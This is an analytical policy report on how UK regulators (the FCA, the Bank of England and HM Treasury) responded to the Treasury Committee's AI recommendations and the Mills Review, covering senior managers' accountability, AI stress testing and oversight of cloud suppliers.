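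Mills's overall verdict, that the framework is "sound", is more reassuring than some of the analysis behind it. He reports that contributors did not want the system changed and that no firm argued against the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime, though firms did want clarity about how the rules apply to AI. This is useful evidence that firms can work within the framework, but they have less reason to notice where it fails their customers. Mills was also assessing rules he had helped to write, with a team drawn from the FCA, for the FCA's own Board, so the review was not an outside assessment. None of this makes him wrong, and he sets out the weak points quite frankly in his table.

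### The seven recommendations

In plain terms, Mills recommends that the FCA should:

1. review how people use general-purpose AI tools for their finances, and whether the regulatory perimeter still fits
2. work more closely with other authorities in the UK and abroad, including on a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms
3. monitor the move to more autonomous AI, and clarify how the existing rules apply to it
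4. expand its AI Lab, so that it can assess AI models for itself
5. lead work on the conditions for AI agents to act for customers, such as proof of identity, consent and liability
6. build its own AI tools for supervising firms and detecting problems across the whole market
7. bring organisations together to develop a free, trustworthy AI service that helps people with money

Only the third closely matches one of the MPs' main recommendations. The first, on chatbots, goes beyond what they asked for in those three.

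Mills words all seven recommendations cautiously, asking the FCA in each to "consider" doing something. The third asks it to "consider monitoring" the move to autonomous AI, which it would almost certainly have to do anyway. Only the first has a deadline, which is three to six months from publication, or early January 2027 at the latest. The MPs had asked for two of their three measures by the end of 2026.

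### How the verdict compares with the MPs'

The MPs' finding that the authorities were "not doing enough" is compatible with Mills's finding that the framework was sound, because authorities can underuse a sound framework. The MPs were judging how the authorities were using their powers in 2025, while Mills was mainly judging whether the rules would still work in 2030. Mills also did not contradict the MPs by advising against a new AI rulebook, because they had not asked for one.

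Mills supports the MPs on several points. He says that without guidance, a gap could open between an AI system's decisions and the person accountable for them. He also warns that a failure at one AI supplier could affect many firms at once, and that nobody can see such risks by looking at firms one at a time.

His description of supervision is even closer to the MPs' complaint. He expects the FCA to move from interventions that are "episodic, often retrospective" to near-continuous monitoring. At present, he says, supervision often depends on firms working out what the rules require, then gathering evidence and sending it to the FCA for review. This fits with David Geale's admission to the MPs that the FCA would probably miss a corrupted model until its outcomes went wrong. Mills never uses the phrase "wait and see", but in practice a supervisor often has to wait if it mostly learns of problems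 after they happen.

Mills also received evidence of harm that the MPs had largely lacked. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups reported several cases in which people had already made poor financial decisions after AI gave them wrong or incomplete information. Debt advisers described having to steer clients back to a safer course after the clients had first asked a general-purpose AI tool. These tools mostly fall outside the Consumer Duty, so the cases do not show that the Duty has failed. They do suggest that the phrase "potentially serious harm" was, if anything, cautious.

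The MPs and Mills disagree mainly about the FCA's record and how urgently it needs to change. The MPs thought the FCA had been too passive, whereas Mills praises its "excellent work" on AI and tells it to continue. He says nobody should rush to write rules, but he wants the groundwork for safe adoption to speed up. He also gives more weight to growth and to AI's benefits for customers, such as help for the 91% of people who do not receive traditional financial advice. His fifth recommendation would make it easier for AI agents to handle people's money. The MPs accepted that AI has benefits, but their main recommendations were all about protection.

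Mills seems to have become more concerned about timing during the review. At the launch he talked about "a range of plausible futures", including machines that reason better than people. By July he wrote that "the ground shifted as we worked", with more than 20 leading AI models released since he started. This makes the lack of deadlines harder to understand. If AI developed faster than he expected in little more than six months, recommendations without deadlines could easily become outdated while the Board considers them.

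### Reception

Law firms and consultancies mostly told their clients to expect continuity. Freshfields' *The Mills Review* (2026) stressed that Mills had proposed neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* agreed that the recommendations were not yet FCA policy, but read them alongside recent remarks by Nikhil Rathi of the FCA and Sarah Breeden of the Bank. It thought regulators increasingly recognised that some targeted measures for AI might be necessary. If Deloitte is right, the regulators have moved some way towards the MPs since November 2025, when the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby endorsed monitoring AI and stepping in if something went wrong.

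Other readers doubted that the FCA could move fast enough. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* suggested that the most pressing issue was perhaps whether supervisory capacity could keep pace. *The Mills Review*, by the risk consultancy Jaywing, called the review "a smart long-term plan" that did not respond to current fraud and cyber attacks, and criticised it for leaving traditional lenders carrying the risk for technology they do not control. Mills devotes a chapter to fraud and cyber attacks, but much of it is about what they will look like by 2030, so Jaywing's criticism of the timing seems fair.

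The most searching criticism came from ShareSoc, which represents individual shareholders. ShareSoc's *The Mills Review* welcomed several of the recommendations and said nobody should call the review complacent. But ShareSoc found the main conclusion "relatively reassuring" for a document that describes so many dangers, and saw a tension in the review listing the risks of autonomous AI while recommending that the FCA help bring it about. ShareSoc believes the regulator is underestimating the risks.

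Mills could reply that AI agents are coming anyway, so it is better to settle questions of identity and liability before the agents are common. This is a good argument for setting conditions early, but a weaker one for encouraging people to use the agents before anyone has tested those conditions.

ShareSoc also raised the loss of skills. Experienced staff can often tell when AI has made a mistake because they used to do the work themselves. ShareSoc asked where the next generation of experts will come from if junior staff leave the analysis to AI. This matters a great deal at level 4, where the main safeguard is a person who can recognise a bad proposal before approving it. Mills acknowledges that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or trust the AI too readily, and that firms will need people with new skills. But he pays less attention to how those people will acquire their judgement.

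The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, responded for the Board on the day of publication. Alder thanked Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with AI. Alder added that the recommendations "build on work the FCA has been doing," but did not accept or reject any of the seven. The Board does not appear to have published a formal decision on them as a set since then. The MPs have not used their inquiry to give a view of the review either. The latest publication on the Treasury Committee's inquiry page is the set of April responses.

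## Telling firms how existing rules apply to AI

The mildest of the Treasury Committee's three main recommendations asked the FCA to explain its existing rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the MPs wanted "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules, such as the Consumer Duty, apply when a firm uses AI. The guidance would also cover how much assurance senior managers should have about an AI system under the Senior Managers Regime, given that they may have to answer for the harm it causes.

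The second subject is more contentious because it concerns individuals. A firm that breaches the Consumer Duty can usually pay compensation and carry on, but a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps can be personally fined and banned from the industry. Executives therefore have good reason to want to know in advance what counts as reasonable.

### What firms said they did not know

Trade bodies told the MPs that firms were unclear about how the rules applied to AI. Innovate Finance, which represents financial technology companies, also argued that the technology conflicted with the rules. Senior managers have a duty to understand and control the risks in their area, but nobody can fully explain how some AI models reach their answers. On this view, even a careful manager who approves such a model will struggle to meet that duty.

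David Geale of the FCA had told the Committee that "I did not understand it" was no defence, but he did not say how much understanding is enough. If a manager has to know why the model gave a particular answer, Innovate Finance is right, and firms cannot safely use the most opaque models for anything important. If a manager only has to know what the model is for, where it tends to go wrong and who would notice, most of the conflict disappears. The FCA appears to take the second view, since its supervisors check a model's controls and results but not its inner workings. It could have settled much of the argument by confirming this in a page of guidance.

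According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA had already consulted on three options: giving one senior manager specific responsibility for AI, adding AI to existing managers' written statements, or publishing guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators told the MPs they still saw no need for a dedicated role. Responsibility for AI therefore remains spread across several managers, which makes guidance on reasonable steps more valuable.

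Unclear rules and fear of personal liability may also have held back firms' use of AI in some areas. Addleshaw Goddard says the MPs appear to have received evidence of this. In a separate briefing, it writes that the regulators have acknowledged that firms need more clarity about how the rules work in practice, particularly for more advanced and generative models.

The evidence that unclear rules discourage firms from using AI in general is weak. Adoption kept rising despite the uncertainty, and trade bodies have an interest in telling regulators that uncertainty is harmful. The claim is more believable for the few uses where a mistake would do the most damage and a named executive would have to explain it. Even there, caution may be the right response to an unreliable tool. Unclear rules can also embolden careless firms, which may assume a practice is acceptable because nobody has told them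 otherwise.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a care worker who drives to her clients' homes needs £900 to repair her car. She applies to an online lender, whose AI model wrongly rejects her application within seconds. A credit reference agency has attached a previous tenant's unpaid debt to her file, and the model, which the lender bought from a software company, gives far too much weight to a single old debt. She misses a week's shifts while she looks for the money elsewhere.

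Four parties had a part in this, and they answer to different people.

| Party | Part in the mistake | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Built a model that overreacts to one old debt | Mainly the lender, under their contract |
| Credit reference agency | Put someone else's debt on her file | The FCA, which authorises such agencies, and the applicant, who can demand a correction under data protection law |
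| Lender | Chose the model and acted on its answer | The FCA, and the applicant through a complaint |
| Senior manager | Ran the part of the business that decides on loans | The FCA, if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps |

A lender cannot hand its duties to a supplier, so an applicant who is refused a loan can complain to the lender without first working out whether the software or the data was at fault. But a refusal does not in itself breach the rules. The Consumer Duty does not entitle anyone to a loan, and a lender has to turn down people who could not afford the repayments.

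The lender's position therefore depends on how carefully it checked the model. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a firm that uses AI to judge creditworthiness should test the results for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and keep records showing that it did so. Errors in credit files are foreseeable, and a test on applicants with one old debt and an otherwise good record would probably have exposed the fault. If the lender never ran such a test, it will struggle to defend itself.

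It is less obvious which manager should answer to the FCA. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally looks after technology, and perhaps on the chief risk officer. But it doubts that the manager in charge of credit applications could avoid responsibility by pointing to them. All three could be responsible for part of the failure, and the danger is that each assumed another had checked the model.

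Addleshaw Goddard looks for the meaning of "reasonable steps" in past enforcement cases, many of them about firms that introduced new IT systems badly. Managers should think carefully about what a tool is for, find out what it depends on, see that staff test it properly, take care over approving it, and watch how it performs. For the manager in charge of credit applications, this might mean:

- asking what the model does when a credit file contains a mistake
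- looking at test results for different groups of applicants as well as the average
- making sure that someone with an urgent need can quickly reach a person who can overturn a refusal
- keeping a record of these decisions and the reasons for them

A manager could do all of this without understanding the mathematics of the model.

Addleshaw Goddard considers the older cases less helpful when software replaces human judgement altogether. The firm imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts average waiting times from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not "personally culpable", but concedes that the point is arguable under the current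 rules.

Much depends on facts this example leaves out. If the tool served 10,000 customers, the 5% would be 500 people. The manager has a strong defence if nobody could have predicted who they would be. But if most of them had irregular incomes and the pilot had included hardly anyone like that, the manager should probably have asked about it. How quickly the manager stopped the tool once complaints arrived also matters. The FCA would also have to decide whether a failure rate of 5%, or even 1%, was ever acceptable for this kind of decision. The MPs wanted guidance on judgements like these.

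### When a person approves each refusal, and when a person only monitors

In the care worker's case, the answer also depends on how much the lender leaves to the AI. Suppose the lender works at level 4 of the Mills Review's autonomy spectrum, so an employee has to approve each refusal before the applicant hears about it. The employee might notice that the debt dates from before the care worker moved to her address. If they miss it, the FCA can at least identify who made the decision and ask what they looked at.

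It would often be unfair to blame that employee, though. If the lender expects each reviewer to handle 200 refusals in a seven-hour day, each applicant gets about two minutes, and the reviewer will probably confirm nearly every refusal. The manager would then have to defend the workload, the training and the information on the reviewer's screen. How often reviewers overturn the model is a useful sign, because if they almost never do, either the model is excellent or nobody is really checking its decisions.

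At level 5, no employee sees the application, and a person only monitors the overall results. The manager's defence then depends almost entirely on choices made before the care worker applied, such as how the lender tested the model and what would trigger an alarm.

Those alarms could easily miss her. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and normally refuses 3,000 of them. After an update, the model wrongly refuses another 60 people. The refusal rate rises from 30% to 30.6%, which looks like ordinary variation. The lender's losses would not reveal the problem either, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

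A lender has to check refusals to find the wrongful ones. Staff could re-examine a random sample, but 100 refusals from that month would include only about two of the 60 wrongful ones. Checking refusals decided by a single piece of data would probably work better. A manager who had arranged such checks would have a respectable defence even though the model failed. Monitoring only the default rate would leave them with little defence.

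A manager who moves from approval to monitoring is still responsible, but the FCA would have fewer individual decisions to examine as evidence and would need to judge the design of the whole system. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, similarly said that when AI acts on people's behalf, the question "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer and more important to get right.

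### What the FCA promised and what Mills recommended

In its April reply, the FCA cited the 2024 AI Update, which came out before the MPs began their inquiry and so was a poor answer to a request for something more practical.

But the FCA promised further guidance after the January report, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Addleshaw Goddard's briefing says that the FCA chose to give examples of good and poor practice, with no new rules.

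The FCA collected some of the examples from the industry. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it used an online survey called the AI Input Zone to ask market participants what good and bad uses of AI looked like. On 8 June 2026 Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wrote that the paper would appear later in the year. FOW (2026) reported that the FCA was discussing governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability with firms. Innovate Finance's complaint was about explainability.

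The Mills Review came out four weeks later, and its respondents had likewise asked for help interpreting existing rules rather than for new ones. Mills wrote that firms and regulators would need to work out how the Senior Managers Regime operates as AI becomes more autonomous. He linked this to his third recommendation, "Monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks".

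Mills agreed with the MPs on the need for clarity, but he did not adopt their deadline for the FCA to publish guidance. He instead expected the FCA to provide clarity "regularly" through its everyday work, including supervision, enforcement, authorisation and the AI Lab.

His method should keep up with the technology better than a single document would, but it is less fair to firms that have little contact with the FCA. A large bank can ask its supervisor what to do, and a start-up in the AI Lab can ask the staff there. Most firms the FCA regulates have no such access. Enforcement is also a slow way to explain a rule, because the FCA can only punish a firm after something has gone wrong.

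The MPs were concerned about AI systems already in use, while the review's third recommendation is mainly about more autonomous ones. The law firm A&O Shearman read the review the same way in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, where it expected both sets of rules to stay as they were, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Yet the care worker's lender could use an ordinary scoring model, with no AI agents, and its managers would still not know how much testing was enough.

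### The case against detailed guidance

Detailed guidance on AI could go out of date quickly. Advice written for a chatbot that answers questions may be of little use for an agent that makes payments. Outdated guidance can do harm if firms keep following it because it is the only official text they have.

Guidance can also become a set of rules in practice. A compliance officer who sees an example of good practice will be tempted to copy it, because it is safe to do what the regulator has praised. A supervisor may then ask any firm that does something different to justify itself. Firms end up following a set procedure, which the Consumer Duty was supposed to move away from.

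Some in the industry wanted help but shared this worry. TheCityUK, which represents UK-based financial and professional services, told the Mills Review that the FCA and firms should first identify where guidance would be most useful. It also asked, in its paper *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, for a format that would preserve the flexibility of the UK's rules.

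The risk that guidance will go out of date is manageable. Advice about testing, records and complaints should last much longer than advice about particular models, which dates quickly. For example, telling lenders to check how a model handles errors in credit files would still make sense in five years. The FCA can also revise a web page at any time.

The worry that guidance will harden into a standard is more serious, but it applies to informal examples too. Before the FCA had published its paper, Ropes & Gray expected it to become a practical benchmark. Firms will treat anything the FCA writes about AI as a standard, so a vague document may leave them with a vague standard. Formal guidance has an advantage because the FCA will generally treat a firm that follows it as having complied with the rule it explains. It is less clear that a firm could rely on examples in the same way.

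### What the FCA had published by December 2026

The FCA published its examples in *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* on 19 October 2026, more than two months before the MPs' deadline. It drew them from its contact with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, including the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing. The supervisory cases matter because they are not limited to firms that volunteered.

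According to LawFuel, the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first two match the subjects the MPs had named. The MPs had not named the third, which is relevant to firms that buy their AI from outside suppliers. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reported that the FCA saw a risk of firms depending too heavily on these suppliers.

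Jessica Rusu of the FCA gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, on the same day to accompany the examples. Latham & Watkins took it as confirmation that the FCA was building Mills's recommendations into its current work. This is the clearest sign that the FCA had taken up the review, but it is not a formal decision by the Board on each recommendation.

Opinions of the examples differed. Latham & Watkins thought them useful enough to advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices. It also advised firms to have evidence ready because supervisors would be looking more closely. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, called the findings "a timely reminder" that firms need clear accountability and proper controls. Bradley added that insurers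 need different controls for each of their many uses of AI because the risks differ.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, was much less impressed, saying that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The article is about senior management's accountability, the issue on which the MPs had most wanted an answer. These views are compatible, because examples can help a compliance team improve its testing without making clear to executives when the FCA would hold them personally responsible.

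| What the MPs asked for | What the FCA published in October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by the end of 2026 | Examples dated 19 October | Met |
| Practical help | Good and poor practice from real firms | Met in form |
| How consumer protection rules apply to AI | Examples on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers | Addressed |
| What is expected of senior managers when AI causes harm | Examples on governance and accountability | Doubtful, if Rundle is right |
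| Comprehensive guidance | Examples in three areas | Probably not met |

The FCA added two more publications in November. On the 19th it launched an online collection of real cases of AI adoption, which the FCA (2026) said would help firms identify "emerging trends and opportunities". The collection may be useful to a firm deciding what to build, but it mainly covers adoption rather than the MPs' questions.

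Five days later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on what it expects of those who want to develop and offer AI agents in financial services. It is closer to Mills's third recommendation, because it deals with AI that can act for itself, and it appeared less than five months after his review. The FCA addressed it to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. That would include companies like the one that built the model in the care worker's case, if they moved into AI agents.

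The FCA may soon have to apply its expectations to real cases. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA was ready to use supervision and enforcement against failings it had detected at more than 200 companies. If the lawyers are right, the FCA has found many more problems than Geale knew of in October 2025, perhaps because it has looked harder. The first case against a senior manager would test what "reasonable steps" means for AI, but only after customers had been harmed.

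## Testing the financial system against AI shocks

The Treasury Committee also wanted the regulators to test how firms would cope with a crisis that AI had caused or made worse. It recommended that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", as quoted by Breeden in the Bank's April reply. Unlike the MPs' other two main recommendations, this one had no deadline. The MPs had found that neither regulator ran AI-specific tests for cyber attacks or market turmoil, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

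A stress test estimates how a firm, or many firms at once, would fare in an imaginary disaster. In the best-known kind, the Bank of England describes a deep recession, and each bank works out how many of its loans would go bad and whether it would have enough capital left. The Bank's *Stress testing* page also describes tests of operational disruption, such as a cyber attack, and system-wide exploratory scenarios, which follow a shock through a particular market or the whole financial system.

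### The cyber tests that already existed

Regulators test individual firms through CBEST, working with each firm on a simulated cyber attack against its people, processes and technology. They base these attacks on current threats, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. This keeps the test realistic, but a firm that does well in spring may face much more capable attackers by autumn if AI improves quickly.

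The Bank has also tested groups of firms together. In 2022 it asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model what would happen if the scheme's data became unreliable. In 2024 it asked firms that provide or use wholesale services to model several hypothetical disruptions. They sent in data and attended workshops on how they would respond.

According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, one finding of the 2024 test was that firms needed to understand disconnection better. If hackers get into one bank, other firms will want to cut their links to it to stop the attack spreading. But if they all do so, the bank cannot make the payments it owes, and the firms waiting for that money may get into trouble too.

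Neither test was about AI, but both are still useful because a bank that has lost its payment system needs a backup whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code. AI mainly changes how fast attackers can work and how many firms they can hit at once, so a plan that relies on healthy banks helping a damaged one may fail if several are damaged at the same time.

### How herding works

The MPs also warned that AI could amplify "herd behaviour" in trading during an economic shock because many firms would make similar automated decisions, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*.

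In an invented example, five funds own shares in the same company, which trade at £100. Bad news lowers the price to £95. Each time a fund sells half of its original holding, the price falls by another £2, and each purchase of the same size raises it by £2.

| Stage | Funds with different models | Funds with similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | £100 | £100 |
| After the news | £95 | £95 |
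| First reaction | One sells, one buys, three hold: £95 | All five sell half: £85 |
| Second reaction | Nobody trades: £95 | All five sell the rest: £75 |

When the models differ, one fund's sale meets another's purchase and the price stays at £95. When they are similar, all five respond to the news by selling. This takes the price to 15% below where it started, which triggers every model to sell the rest of its holding. The news accounts for £5 of the total £25 fall, and the funds' selling for the other £20.

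None of the five models has malfunctioned, and each has limited its owner's losses, so a supervisor who examined the funds one at a time might find nothing wrong. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee thought in November 2026 that AI agents could amplify market stress even when each one was working as intended.

Real markets have many more investors, and bargain hunters would probably start buying well before the price fell to £75. This would help less if a fund had borrowed to buy shares, because its lenders may force it to sell before the price recovers.

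Herding also happens without AI. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries. Some of them cut their positions, which seems to have contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs. AI could make such episodes worse if many firms rely on the same few models, or milder if the models' decisions differ more than those of human traders.

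### The Bank's reply in April

Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee had told the MPs that the dangers to the whole system were still hypothetical, but he also discussed the potential value of AI stress tests. These positions are consistent because stress tests are designed for disasters that have not happened.

Breeden cited Hall's evidence in the Bank's reply and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were "valuable tools". She then described what the Bank was doing:

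- It was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, so that its wider stress tests would cover a broad range of outcomes.
- It was working to include AI scenarios in various cyber and operational tests.
- It was developing simulations with other countries' authorities, to find out when AI agents that trade in markets might herd.

The simulations became Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers will have AI agents manage investment portfolios in an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike.

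This did not meet the recommendation in April. The MPs wanted firms to be better prepared, but the scenario analysis mainly informs the Bank, and the simulations test artificial traders. Only the cyber scenarios would test real firms, and the Bank had not finished them. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) was accurate, but readers could easily take its headline to mean that the Bank was already running the tests the MPs had asked for.

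The Bank has a good reason to start with simulations. The five-fund example depends on the assumption that similar models make similar decisions. If the Bank built a market-wide test on that assumption and it proved wrong, firms would spend months preparing for the wrong crisis. But Breeden gave no date by which the simulations would lead to a test of real firms.

The MPs had also addressed the recommendation to the FCA. None of the work the FCA cited in its April defence measures how a shock would spread between firms. This matters for herding because the FCA is the main supervisor of most fund managers, which the Bank does not supervise individually.

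### What the Mills Review offered

Wholesale markets, where herding matters most, were outside the remit of the Mills Review, but the review describes how similar models could cause trouble in retail finance. Firms that use such models to set prices, recommend investments or decide on loans could amplify market movements or all withdraw from the same group of customers. For example, if four lenders use similar models that all start to mark down people with seasonal jobs, a fruit picker refused by one lender will probably be refused by the other three, although no lender meant to shut her out of borrowing altogether.

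The Mills Review concludes that to catch such problems, supervisors will need to monitor correlations between firms, map what they all depend on, and start "stress-testing how systems behave together". The mention of stress-testing supports the MPs' recommendation in principle, but it is a single phrase in a passage about supervision.

Mills's firmer proposal, part of his second recommendation, is that the authorities consider a framework specifically for AI incidents that affect several firms or authorities. The authorities already have a shared plan for disruptions across the sector, whatever the technology involved. The new framework would set out when to escalate a problem, who is responsible for what and how everyone should communicate. The authorities could then test it in exercises, with foreign counterparts where relevant.

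Such a plan would help if, for example, an AI model that 40 firms use to screen payments began blocking genuine ones on a Friday evening. The plan would settle in advance who contacts the supplier and who decides whether all the firms should switch the model off, which might let fraudulent payments through. A stress test would still be needed to estimate how much damage the firms could absorb in the meantime.

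### Mythos and the authorities' response

In April 2026, the month of the Bank's reply, financial authorities were alarmed that Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model from the US company Anthropic, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the model could be "a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK’s financial system*. Anthropic planned to give UK financial firms access to the model, which would let them look for weaknesses in their own systems.

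On 22 April the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together the authorities and large financial firms, met to discuss Mythos. It concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group includes some of the firms whose readiness was in question, none of which had undergone an AI-specific stress test.

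The authorities sounded less confident three weeks later, on 15 May, when the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury published a joint statement that called the latest models a step-change in capability. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026), they told firms to take active steps to protect themselves and to detect and contain attacks. The text on the FCA's website adds that firms should consider automated defences that can work as fast as an AI attacker. The statement involved no check on whether firms had made these preparations.

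The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* shows why the authorities were worried. The government's AI Security Institute had asked the AI model GPT-5.5 to work out, without the source code, how a piece of software operated. It finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, whereas a human expert would need around 12 hours. The latest models had also completed two simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed. But nobody was defending those networks, so the results do not show that AI could break into a well-protected bank.

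AI can also cause disruption by helping defenders. The report notes that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. If a bank rushes to install a large number of such fixes, one may cause an outage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at businesses around the world in 2024. If it waits, attackers can study the published fixes to find the weaknesses. A good AI cyber test would therefore include outages caused by rushed fixes as well as attacks by hackers.

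### Breeden's speech at Sintra

Sarah Breeden addressed both of the MPs' fears on 30 June, at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Cyber attacks were her most immediate concern. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before, and should improve their tools for stress-testing it. The MPs had asked for something similar five months earlier.

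Breeden said the simulation work could explore whether market-wide "circuit breakers or kill switches" were needed to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made this sound more advanced than it was.

A circuit breaker would have helped in the example of the five funds. If trading stopped whenever the price fell below £90, it would have stopped at £89, after the third fund sold. People would then have had time to check whether the news justified the fall. But unless somebody changed the models or found new buyers, the other two funds might have sold as soon as the market reopened.

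Breeden was also more doubtful about the existing rules than in April, when she called them flexible and effective. She now said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that expecting a human to check everything an agent does was probably unrealistic. The Bank had not changed its policy, but it had become more willing to say publicly that the policy might not be enough.

### The tests planned by December 2026

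In April, the Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. By November, according to Business Quarter, it thought that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, which would leave firms and regulators less time to react. It still considered the use of agents in the most important parts of the system limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

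The Bank took longer to settle its plans for cyber testing than Breeden's letter had suggested. In July, UK Finance wrote that the Bank was still considering AI scenarios for CBEST and a similar scheme, with an emphasis on several firms failing at once. In November, the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational stress test would include a scenario involving the most advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the test would examine how firms and the wider sector respond to incidents and restore services. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.

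The industry would find it hard to argue that such testing is unnecessary. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

| Exercise | What it covers | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational stress test, 2026 | Failure of a cloud company and other suppliers | Under way; findings due in summer 2027 |
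| Exercise for the authorities | Several incidents at once involving advanced AI | Scheduled for December |
| Operational stress test, 2027 | Disruption and cyber attacks involving advanced AI | Announced |
| Private markets scenario | A global recession, with a fall in the value of AI companies | Under way; due to finish in 2027 |
| Project Logos | Whether AI portfolio managers make similar decisions | Under way, with simulated traders only |
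| Next system-wide scenario | Undecided; AI turmoil is one option | Under discussion |

The December exercise resembles the testing that Mills proposed, because it covers how authorities coordinate when several incidents happen together. The 2027 test is the first in the table that would put real firms through a cyber crisis designed around AI. It should largely meet the MPs' demand on cyber attacks if enough firms take part. The Bank of England invites all firms that matter to the whole financial system, in rotation, but they can decline.

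Its timing is less satisfactory. The Bank launched the 2026 test in April and will publish the findings about 15 months later. If the 2027 test follows the same timetable, its findings will appear in summer 2028. The July *Financial Stability Report* cites an estimate that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it could double almost four times between the start of the test and the publication of its findings. Firms that take part will learn something much sooner, but other firms may have to wait for the published findings, and the scenario may be out of date by then.

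The Bank has made less progress on the market shocks named in the recommendation. Its private markets exercise includes some disruption from AI, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). But in that scenario, AI companies lose value and the technology's development slows. This tests the effect on people who have invested in AI, while the MPs were worried about AI making investment decisions.

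The next system-wide scenario could fill this gap. The Bank already runs such exercises in several rounds so that firms can react to one another, which is how herding develops. People familiar with the discussions told the reporters that AI turmoil was among the options but that the Bank had not yet decided. The delay has probably done little harm so far, because few firms let AI agents execute trades. It would be much harder to defend if that changed quickly, since the Bank would need many months to design and run a test.

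## Bringing cloud and AI suppliers under supervision

In their third recommendation, the MPs said that HM Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" as critical third parties by the end of 2026. These companies supply banks and insurers with computing power and AI, and designation would let the regulators oversee them directly for the first time.

The MPs aimed this criticism mainly at HM Treasury, because neither the Bank nor the FCA can designate a supplier. In a passage that Breeden quotes in the Bank's reply, they wrote that it was "not clear to us why HM Treasury has been so slow" to use powers it had held for over a year. They wanted the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal recommendation to the Treasury.

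Their underlying worry was that so many firms depend on so few suppliers. At the Treasury Committee's hearing in November 2025, Hillier said that three companies provide 73% of cloud services in the UK. Rigby replied that cloud is not the same as AI, and Hillier answered that the two overlap a great deal. Both had a point, because banks can rent AI models from the same companies that store their data, but some of the best-known AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are not mainly cloud companies.

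### How the regime works

Financial firms must manage their own suppliers. A bank that rents servers, for example, must check the supplier, monitor its performance and plan for its failure, and a supervisor can ask the bank to prove it has done so. This works well enough when the supplier matters only to that bank.

Having each firm check its own suppliers works less well when many firms depend on the same one. Suppose 20 banks rent servers from one cloud company, and each plans to move its most important services to the same second company if the first fails. Each plan may look sound to a supervisor who reads it on its own. But if the second company has room for only six banks, the other 14 will have no backup. No bank could have discovered this by checking its own supplier more carefully, because banks do not see their rivals' plans.

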